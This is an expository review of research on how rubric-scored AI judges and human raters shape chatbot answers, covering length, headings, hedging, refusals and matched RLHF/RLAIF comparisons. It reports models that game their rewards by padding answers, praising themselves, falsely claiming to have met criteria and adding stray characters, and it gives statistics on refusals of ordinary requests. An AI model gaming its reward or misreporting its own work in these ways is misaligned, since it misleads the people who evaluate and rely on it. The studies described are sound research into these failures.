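To count the first feature fairly, someone has to list the likely criteria from the question before reading the answer. Otherwise it's too easy to find a criterion for every paragraph.

A rough test for rubric-shaped structure is to delete a passage or swap two of them. A rubric-shaped answer mostly still works afterward because each passage earned its points separately, whereas a recipe fails if a step is missing. Length doesn't establish this structure, since a long essay can develop one argument and a 60-word answer can consist of five unconnected points. Lists and bold type don't establish it either, since a recipe needs numbered steps whether people or an AI judged the chatbot.

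### Why rubrics pay for coverage

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version of their method, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

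An essential item has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Items that describe mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and the judge has this invented rubric:

| What the judge looks for | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A clear yes | Essential | 1.0 |
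| Advice to cool the rice quickly | Important | 0.7 |
| Advice to reheat it until it is steaming hot | Important | 0.7 |
| How long it keeps | Optional | 0.3 |
| No suggestion to leave it out for hours | Pitfall | 0.9 |

"Yes, but cool it quickly first" earns 2.6 of the 3.6 points, or 72%. An answer that clearly says yes and has a section each on cooling, reheating and storage earns 100%. Someone standing in the kitchen with a pan of rice would probably prefer the short answer. A third answer that discusses cooling, reheating and storage but never says yes also earns 72%. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that this is a general weakness of adding up points, because quite different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward.

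A short answer can also earn 100% under this formula, such as "Yes: cool it quickly, use it within a month, and reheat it until it's steaming hot", which has no headings. Long answers help because the chatbot usually can't see the rubric and has to guess what is in it. Suppose a passage about containers matches an important item for one question in five. It adds 0.7/3.6, or 19 percentage points, to the score for that question, an average gain of about 4 points per question. It doesn't lower the score for the other four questions, because no item penalises padding, but the reader still has to read it.

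Real rubrics have the same bias. Gunjal and colleagues include one for a question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene and requests an explanation and examples. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol, which would earn only 36% if graded strictly with the weights above. It should lose marks for the missing explanation, but the rubric also has an optional item, "Enhanced Detail", that rewards additional examples. Even a pitfall can reward an addition. In a rubric about treating a patient's acidosis, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so a response avoids it by including a warning.

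Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving out the pitfalls, and the trained model still scored 37.2% on a health benchmark. They suggest that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes an answer will contain, so the pitfalls these models write don't penalise answers much.

### Longer answers, and some shorter ones

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items into those that reward an answer for containing something and those that require it to be correct or to leave something out. The first kind carried 90.2% of the weight and the second 8.6%. A typical item of the first kind, reprinted in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), checks for a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy.

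Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with medical rubrics of this sort. After training, it met 42.5% of the items that reward content, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When three leading AI models used the rubrics to compare its answers with those from before training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers again without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and relevance by 1.10.

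The same three AI models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from the rubric. But no people took part in that comparison, and human readers might have judged the extra length more harshly or more leniently. The researchers also trained only once for each combination of subject and judge, and they describe the link between rubric items and longer answers as a correlation.

Researchers found one habit of AI judges that could encourage a separate passage for each criterion. In about a fifth of the cases where the judge used in training gave credit that all three stronger models rejected, it had accepted a passage on the right general topic in place of the specific claim. A heading that names the topic might therefore earn points even if the text under it is vague. Nobody seems to have tested this effect on its own, but it would be worth testing because it would explain headings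 as well as length.

The choice of judge also matters a lot. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same starting model with the same rubrics but five different AI judges. Each judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so it could mark down padding. The table shows the length of the trained models' answers to 1,000 health questions for four of the judges and for two changes to the training.

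| Training | Average length (characters) | Answers of at least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, with LoRA | 1,629 | 1.4% |

The test cut answers off at about 1,024 tokens, so the longest averages are probably too low. The paper's text also gives a different average for GPT-4o mini, 2,930 characters, which is still far above the starting length. All four judges made the model's answers longer, so adding up points item by item can't be the only cause. The answers were longest with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had used it as their accurate judge because it agreed with the stronger models on 92% of items, so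 a judge can apparently apply criteria well and still lead a model to write very long answers.

The last two rows make it harder to infer the judge from length. LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters, brought the length almost back to where it started, even though it has nothing to do with who judges the answers. The length penalty did the same, and the model trained with it scored slightly higher than the one trained without it.

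Liu and colleagues mainly studied how to combine judges. A model trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307 on the health benchmark, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the models trained by each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. This filter would not remove a preference that both judges share, such as one for thorough answers, because a shared preference causes no disagreement.

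Rubrics can also make answers shorter. In *Autorubric*'s small training run with expert-curated criteria, the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The criteria checked whether the model had followed complicated instructions, and an answer that follows instructions closely probably has less room for extras. The test used only 81 prompts, but it shows that using an AI judge with a checklist doesn't always lead to long answers.

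### Answers that praise themselves

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. In the early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined the answers with suspiciously high rewards and built a filter against two patterns. One was opening praise for the user's question, as in "This is a great question." The other was praise for the answer itself, such as a closing note that the response is well structured and follows the latest guidelines. Any answer with either pattern scored zero, however good the rest was.

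The filter's instructions are precise enough for an outsider to use. Opening praise counts only if the first sentence praises the question, so "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't qualify. Self-praise is any favourable description of "this response" or something similar, including in a note or after a bold label. Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable with the filter, but they don't say how often either pattern occurred before it, so there is no rate to compare with other chatbots.

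Claims of compliance are similar to self-praise. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained with rubrics increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores anyway. The researchers searched for the claims by keyword, then had a judge score the answers again with instructions not to give credit for claims alone. By step 600, all eight sampled answers had full marks for 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric could not score an honest answer above one that merely claimed to be complete.

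Self-praise was also among the biases that Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced, although it was slow to become a habit in their study. In these two cases, it arose without anyone deliberately introducing a bias. Self-praise probably works because a judge checking for a required element reads a sentence announcing that element and counts it as present.

Developers know about the problem. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says that when it trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, the model compared pairs of its own answers to open-ended tasks against a mixture of rubrics. Some rubrics set out the company's core values for the assistant, some were meant to stop the model from gaming the reward, and some came from the company's data team. Moonshot AI says it also checked answers to tasks with complex instructions for false claims of having followed an instruction, and penalised answers that exceeded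 a length limit set for each type of task. If these measures worked as intended, even a model that judged itself against rubrics would write answers with little self-praise and of ordinary length.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a remedy called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This should make a single badly worded item harder to exploit. It probably has less effect on coverage, since the model still earns reward for meeting an item whenever that item is left in.

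### An AI judge, or only written criteria?

Rubrics can push a model away from rubric-shaped structure as well as towards it. Huang and colleagues wrote one for a "plain narrative" style that asks for short, simple sentences and penalises anything formulaic. In an example they print, the trained model is asked when it has felt most alive and answers with a story about a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. The story has a title but no lists, section headings or remarks about how well it meets the request. Its language isn't especially plain ("My body was a symphony of ache"), but a reader couldn't tell from its layout that an AI judge had scored the model against a checklist.

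Criteria written by people can also favour coverage. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards content and 22.5% penalises errors or unwanted material. That's more balanced than the rubrics they trained on, where the figures were 90.2% and 8.6%, but it still favours content. It's much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong. The written guidelines that companies give human raters may have the same slant.

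People also reward formatting without a guideline. Gunjal and colleagues mention that reward models fitted to preferences tend to rely on length and quirks of formatting, a known weakness. Most of the WildChat users with a clear preference wanted well-structured answers, and the annotators in ResearchQA favoured longer ones by a wide margin. The six AI judges that Maia Polo and colleagues compared favoured bold text more than people did, but people may still like it quite a lot. So the first three features on the list have plausible human causes, and headings are common among chatbots in general.

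Rubrics and AI judges are still linked in practice. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, and their medical rubrics had 7.5 items on average. Checking every item for all 16 answers to 20,000 questions takes about 2.4 million decisions in one pass through the data, and these have to be made while training is running. A developer wouldn't use people for that. But a reward model fitted to people's rubric verdicts on a few tens of thousands of answers could do the scoring, and that would still be human feedback.

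Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose rubric-shaped structure appears in 60% of chatbots whose AI judge used a rubric that rewards coverage, and in 20% of all others. If half of the AI-judged chatbots had such a rubric, 40% of AI-judged chatbots have the structure, compared with 20% of human-judged ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing the structure raises an undecided reader's probability of AI feedback from 50% to 67%. If guidelines for human raters raise the share among human-judged chatbots to 35%, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 53%.

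I would therefore read the mark as evidence of written criteria that reward coverage, and only weakly as evidence of who applied them.

Claims of compliance may be the exception. They are probably rarer than headings, and a person who has just read an answer can see whether a claimed derivation is there. But nobody has measured how often such claims mislead human raters, and because some developers now filter them out, their absence is almost no evidence of whether the judge was a human or an AI.

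## Hedging, caveats and refusals

People also blame AI feedback for chatbots' hedging, which can mean at least four different habits. A judge may reward one of these habits while penalising another. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

| Habit | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "Probably not, but I'm not sure how it affects your particular tablets." |
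| Safety caveat | "It can raise blood pressure and weaken some tablets, so check with a pharmacist first." |
| AI disclaimer | "As an AI, I'm not a doctor, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice." |

Stated uncertainty is about whether a claim is true. A safety caveat warns about the risk of acting on an answer, and can appear even when the facts are certain. An AI disclaimer is about the speaker, and a refusal leaves the question unanswered.

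Counting hedges, caveats and refusals together can hide an effect completely. In a made-up example, a model expresses uncertainty in 100 of 1,000 answers and refuses in 20. If training on AI feedback cuts the uncertain answers to 60 and raises the refusals to 60, the total stays at 120.

Searching for stock phrases can also miscount hedges as refusals. One test answer in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" but then answers the question, so a search for "I cannot" would count it as a refusal.

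A model's habits can also change together. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. A judge who dislikes only uncertainty might therefore train away some refusals too.

### How people treat stated uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets behind an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the losing answers and 4.47% of the winning ones. In direct comparisons, people chose uncertain answers 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favour expressions of certainty either, so plain statements did best. One of the datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, which suggests that people may not have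 made all of these choices.

Training can magnify a bias as small as 9%. If uncertain answers win 91 times for every 100 wins by plain ones, then by the formula for ideal training, with β at 0.1 as before, the odds of an uncertain answer fall by about 60%. A model that expressed uncertainty in 20% of its answers before training would do so in about 9% afterward.

The reward model's scores were much more extreme than the human choices. When Zhou and colleagues gave it short replies to questions about capital cities, plain replies scored 4.03 on average and uncertain ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies that a plain reply would be preferred to an uncertain one 99.7% of the time. The replies were artificial, so the reward model may react less strongly to uncertainty in a full answer.

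In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions with RLHF expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, while the earlier versions did the opposite. The versions also differed in other training, so RLHF isn't the only possible cause.

People can use expressions of uncertainty well, even if raters mark them down. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, players decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up. When the agent sounded sure only if it was right, and unsure only if it was wrong, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

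Raters may dislike uncertain answers partly because they mistake a tentative tone for inaccuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.) Cautious answers also got the lowest overall ratings. Refusals don't seem to explain this, since the researchers excluded them when comparing tones and say that including them wouldn't significantly change the conclusions.

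### How AI judges treat it

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five older AI judges. In one task, a judge was given a question and a reference answer and had to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the facts.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain wording | Correct answers accepted, uncertain wording |
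|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

These figures are for answers that GPT-4 wrote. Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the wording was uncertain. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted slightly more, but the effect of uncertainty on its judgments depended on the task. When asked to choose the better of a correct and an incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 92.9% of the time if both were plainly worded and 86.3% if only the correct one was worded uncertainly.

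Nine people also did the first task with 100 of the answers in each wording. The uncertain phrases barely affected their accuracy, which was 87.3% with plain answers and 87.0% with uncertain ones. But AI judges aren't alone in penalising uncertainty. People did so too in Zhou and colleagues' datasets, where they chose the answer they preferred, as in preference training, instead of checking answers against a reference.

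AI judges may penalise expressed uncertainty more heavily than people do. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it favoured the stronger one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added uncertain phrases to the stronger model's answers, that fell to 22.8%, which cuts its odds of winning to about a fifth of what they were. This isn't really comparable with the 9% cut in the odds implied by the human choices, because the researchers added these phrases on purpose, whereas the human data contain whatever uncertainty the models happened to express, perhaps when it was appropriate. For a fair test, people would need to judge the altered answers too.

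More recent evidence also supports this. Wedgwood and colleagues' AI judges liked answers that embrace uncertainty less than people did. However, an answer can embrace uncertainty about how to live in a new city without saying "I'm not sure" about a fact.

If the AI penalty were twice the human one, the model that started at 20% would end up at about 4% instead of 9%. Someone who doesn't know the starting point can't use that difference to identify the source, so a confident tone alone is weak evidence of either human or AI feedback.

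### Judges who see the same thing and disagree

How much a judge penalizes uncertainty depends on whether it detects that an answer is tentative and how much weight it gives that. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges first chose the better answer overall, then identified which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, factual correctness and explicit uncertainty.

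The judges often agreed about the answers' attributes even when they disagreed about which answer was better. For one pair of answers about home workouts, the researchers excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the answers, and the other 19 split 8 to 11 over which was better. Yet all 19 rated the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight rated the other answer more insightful.

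Across all the pairs, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which excludes many close calls. Agreement was much lower for some attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

The same thing can happen with a tentative answer. Every judge may notice that it is the more tentative of the two, but some may prefer it as more honest while others mark it down as vague. To measure such priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choice from its attribute comparisons:

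P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d records which answer has more of one attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is a constant. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only about 0.6. For example, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while its successor, Gemma 4 31B, weighted following instructions above correctness.

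Seven people showed the same pattern in 21 cases chosen because the AI judges disagreed about them. Pairs of people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time, though the researchers had picked only two or three attributes for each case. This shows that this kind of disagreement isn't unique to AI, but the sample is too small to show whether people give uncertainty more or less weight than AI judges do.

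An outsider may therefore have no single "AI attitude" to uncertainty to look for. A judge's attitude can also be changed. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and refitted only the weights to reference labels, many of them from people. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. A developer could use this method to bring an AI judge's treatment of uncertainty closer to people's, and the resulting chatbot would then differ less from one trained on human feedback. Written criteria could have much the same effect, since a developer can use a rubric to request or forbid frank admissions of doubt.

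### Refusals and disclaimers in Chatbot Arena

The best evidence on refusals comes from Pasch, who analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. He sorted the answers with a classifier from his earlier study of user votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. It also identifies disclaimers, where the answer mentions a concern or limitation but still helps. Ethical disclaimers correspond roughly to safety caveats, and technical ones to AI disclaimers.

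Users called 31% of ordinary comparisons a tie, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama. The table therefore excludes ties and shows the share of the remaining comparisons that each kind of answer won, calculated from Pasch's win-to-loss ratios.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 44% | 48% | 45% |
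| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The large difference between users and AI judges is in ethical refusals. Pasch also estimated how much each habit lowers an answer's chance of winning outright, after adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of answer it faced. Ethical refusals lowered that chance by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Technical refusals lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite. Careless judging could shrink all of GPT-4o's penalties but not reverse their order.

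Disclaimers show no such divide between human and AI judges. Answers with ethical disclaimers lose 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama, and those with technical disclaimers lose 9, 6 and 12, so the human figure lies between the two AI figures in both cases. The adjustment for length matters here, because the table shows no clear penalty for ethical disclaimers. Answers with caveats may well be longer, and the extra length may offset the penalty.

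Even the AI judges usually preferred the other answer to a refusal. If GPT-4o's verdict on ethical refusals were the same for every request, a refusal rate of 20% would fall to about 0.2% under the formula for ideal training, again with β at 0.1. Chatbots still refuse, so refusals must beat the other answer on some requests, or developers must teach refusals separately. Probably both are true. An outsider should therefore compare refusals by type of request, since a chatbot's overall refusal rate may depend more on its developer's safety policy than on who judged its answers.

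### AI judging or safety training?

Pasch suggests that the AI judges favour ethical refusals because they were trained to prioritise safety, but he notes that his data can't establish the cause. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both had such training, so comparing them with users can't separate its effect from the effect of being an AI.

Differences between judges favour Pasch's explanation. Llama penalised ethical refusals about twice as heavily as GPT-4o did. Among Wedgwood and colleagues' judges, only Claude favoured answers that met potentially sensitive requests noticeably less than people did. If judges were lenient on refusals simply because they are language models, their leniency should vary less. Cao and colleagues' results also fit, since judges that chose different winners still agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful. The judges seem to recognise harm in much the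 same way but weight it differently.

Safety training isn't needed for every refusal, however. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a strict threshold for accepting answers was enough.

A third explanation, unrelated to AI, is that arena users wrote the requests themselves, so a refusal left them without something they wanted, whereas GPT-4o was judging other people's requests. Paid raters usually judge other people's requests too. If they also mind ethical refusals less than arena users do, the gap in Pasch's data is partly due to whether the judge wrote the request.

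Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered the scores raters gave more than any of the other nine errors studied, even though the raters hadn't written the requests. But the requests were reasonable, for things like summaries and product descriptions, so this doesn't show how raters would treat a refusal to help with something dangerous. A developer who tells paid raters to choose the less harmful answer could easily get labels that reward refusals.

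Two additions to Pasch's design would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could have people judge responses to requests they hadn't written, and could compare two versions of one AI judge, with and without safety training. If the people judged like GPT-4o, the main cause would be whether the judge had written the request. If only the safety-trained version favoured ethical refusals, the main cause would be the training.

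### What else people dislike about refusals

People react better to softened refusals, and AI judges seem to prefer them too, so a chatbot could have learned to soften its refusals from either kind of feedback. Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses for *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). Responses that gave general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that AI judges favoured refusals that propose a solution or encourage the user to seek help over ones that merely decline.

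Arena users punished moral explanations most, but, like headings, these explanations are too common among chatbots to reveal much about any one of them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds.

People can also dislike it when a chatbot refuses to answer because it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Explaining the refusal helped, but average satisfaction across all responses was still slightly lower than among participants who saw no refusals. Feedback from raters with the same preference would train a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

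How much people mind refusals depends on the setting. Chatbots sometimes refuse a request but answer a nearly identical one, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal lowered that rate by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. Users weren't rating the answers, but the variation suggests that "human feedback" covers a range of attitudes too. Kireyev notes that the same method would work for hedging. Adding an AI judge's verdicts on the same answers would then come close to the missing comparison of human and AI feedback on stated uncertainty.

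We also can't determine how trained models behave from evidence about verdicts. Lee and colleagues' model trained on AI labels gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels. These rates don't show which model refused more often, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

The table shows the direction in which each source of feedback would likely push a model on ordinary requests if there were no separate safety policy.

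| Habit | Under human feedback | Under AI feedback | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Less | Less, possibly by more | Good that both reduce it; weak on which reduces it more, since no study cited here asked both for preferences between the same altered answers |
| Safety caveat | Slightly less at a given length | Slightly less at a given length | Weak; the penalties are small, and the two AI judges fall on either side of users |
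| AI disclaimer | Less | Less, though Claude may favour them | Weak, for the same reason, and the exception rests on one judge |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | Much less when users judge their own requests; unknown for paid raters with safety guidelines | Less, but by a smaller margin; possibly more for harmful requests | Good for the gap between arena users and two older judges; weak on its cause |
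| Refusal for lack of ability | Less | Less, by a similar or larger margin | Moderate; a large sample, but from one site and two judges |

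## Models trained on human and on AI feedback, compared directly

Evidence about verdicts can only predict how a trained model will write. A more direct test is to train two copies of one model, one on human verdicts and one on AI verdicts, and compare their answers. Both copies need the same prompts, candidate answers, training method and drift penalty, so that they differ only in whose verdicts they were trained on. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalises this idea. In its framework, each pair of answers can have a human label and an AI label, and the AI judge is biased wherever its probability of preferring the first answer differs from that of humans.

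An experiment with bold headings shows how sensitive this kind of comparison can be. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used DPO to train a small Llama model on pairs of answers, one with three bold headings and the other with two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, when the answer with three headings always won, and fell to 1.1 when the answer with two always won. Both runs used the same texts, so the choice of winner alone caused the difference. Real judges are less consistent than this rule, but if people and an AI judge reliably disagreed about headings, two models trained on the same answers, one with each set of verdicts, should differ in how many headings they use.

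When two training runs differ in more than the judge, it's easy to mistake other causes for the judge's influence. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on AI preferences averaged 654 characters per answer in helpful dialogue, while one trained on a fixed dataset, presumably with its original human labels, averaged 275. Both runs used DPO, but the AI judge kept comparing fresh answers from the changing model, while the other model learned only from the answers in the dataset. That difference could also have affected length. Length also varied widely with the training method, as four methods that all used AI scores produced averages from 185 to 502 characters. On prompts about harmlessness, the AI-trained DPO model wrote the shorter answers, 45 characters against 115.

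### Summaries and dialogue at Google

Lee and colleagues came much closer to a matched comparison. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, to be helpful in dialogue and to be harmless in dialogue. The much larger PaLM 2 L relabelled pairs of answers that people had already judged. For dialogue, the human-labelled and AI-labelled reward models started from the same saved version of a model. For summaries, only the AI-labelled reward model started from a version already fine-tuned to summarise, so a difference in the summaries' style could partly come from the starting point.

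Human raters then ranked the trained models' answers. The adjusted figures in the table estimate how often an answer would win if both were the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
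| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither unadjusted head-to-head result differs significantly from an even split. But raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Adjusting for length raised the figures only slightly, to 91% for AI feedback and 78% for human feedback.

Two models can be equally popular and write quite differently, so the even split does not show that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable, although people often cite it as evidence that they are. If half of all readers preferred lists and half preferred prose, a model that always writes lists and one that always writes prose would each win 50% of the time, even though anyone could easily tell them apart.

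Raters liked the two chatbots equally, but the reward models used to train them differed in accuracy. On held-out pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the summary people preferred 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%.

The summaries sent to the raters averaged 132 characters from the starting model, 161 after human feedback and 164 after AI feedback. Both kinds of feedback made them more than a fifth longer, so an outsider could hardly use the extra length to tell whether the judge was a human or an AI. Shared criteria may be part of the reason, since the AI judge's prompt resembled instructions for human raters and included good coverage of the post as a criterion.

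Lee and colleagues also read the summaries to look for other differences. Many of the summaries were similar, but the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, such as an age of 20 for a poster who hadn't given one. The model trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and it ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that.

A stock question like this could be a useful mark, but the human-trained model also ends some of the printed examples with a question, such as "Who is right here?". Many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary will often end with a question. Annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written each summary, and the researchers found no significant difference between the models. These patterns still need to be tested before they can be treated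 as marks of either kind of feedback.

Both models learned to add stray full stops or spaces at the end of a summary. Lee and colleagues suspect that this exploited the reward models. They removed the extra characters before the raters saw the summaries, so the characters didn't affect the win rates.

Two of the researchers' decisions probably made the models more alike. They tried several prompts for the AI judge and used the one whose labels best matched human labels. For summaries, the labels matched 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on this dataset. The researchers also used an AI judge to help choose the final version of each model, including the one trained on human feedback. They picked from four high-reward checkpoints, based on the AI judge's comparisons with the starting model and their own reading of a dozen examples.

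The way AI feedback reaches a model can matter more to readers than whether the feedback comes from an AI or from people. In another test on summaries, PaLM 2 XS was the judge for two models. One learned from a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, and the other received the judge's scores directly. Raters preferred the second model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length. That gap was wider than the one between the human-trained and AI-trained models.

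A 160-character summary also has little room for many of the proposed marks, such as headings, caveats or a separate passage for each criterion. Similar summaries therefore don't rule out larger differences in ordinary chat.

### Crowdworkers and simulated crowdworkers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback on more varied requests. They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters and tested it by training some models on human verdicts and others on AI verdicts. They started with LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Crowdworkers and AI judges then chose between its answers to another 10,000 instructions. The AI verdicts came from 13 set-ups of three OpenAI models, and the researchers flipped a quarter of these verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency.

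They fitted reward models to each set of verdicts and used them in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Expert iteration fine-tunes the chatbot on the answers picked this way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the usual drift penalty. The table shows the average answer length in characters.

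| Method | Human verdicts | Simulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 278 | 278 |
| Best of 4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best of 16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best of 128 | 680 | 705 |
| Expert iteration, best of 4 | 422 | 407 |
| Expert iteration, best of 16 | 458 | 458 |
| Expert iteration, best of 128 | 525 | 528 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

In every row but the last, answer lengths under human and AI feedback differ by less than 4%, and both kinds of feedback make answers much longer than the starting model's. Expert iteration is the best guide to how trained models behave, because it changes the chatbot itself and has no drift penalty that might differ between the two runs.

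The PPO row stands out as an apparent exception, with answers 240 characters longer under simulated feedback. This gap can't be attributed to the verdicts alone, because the researchers set the drift penalty to 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. The right setting depends on the scale of the rewards, so the simulated run wasn't necessarily ten times freer to drift. Answer length also depends on when training stops. With human feedback, the average was 683 characters after 40 steps and 496 after 200, a change almost as large as the gap between the two judges.

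Dubois and colleagues also found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%, which fits the similar lengths of the trained models' answers. People preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated raters, so lists would be weak evidence of human feedback in this experiment. But Dubois and colleagues didn't count lists in the trained models' answers. They reported only length and printed a few examples.

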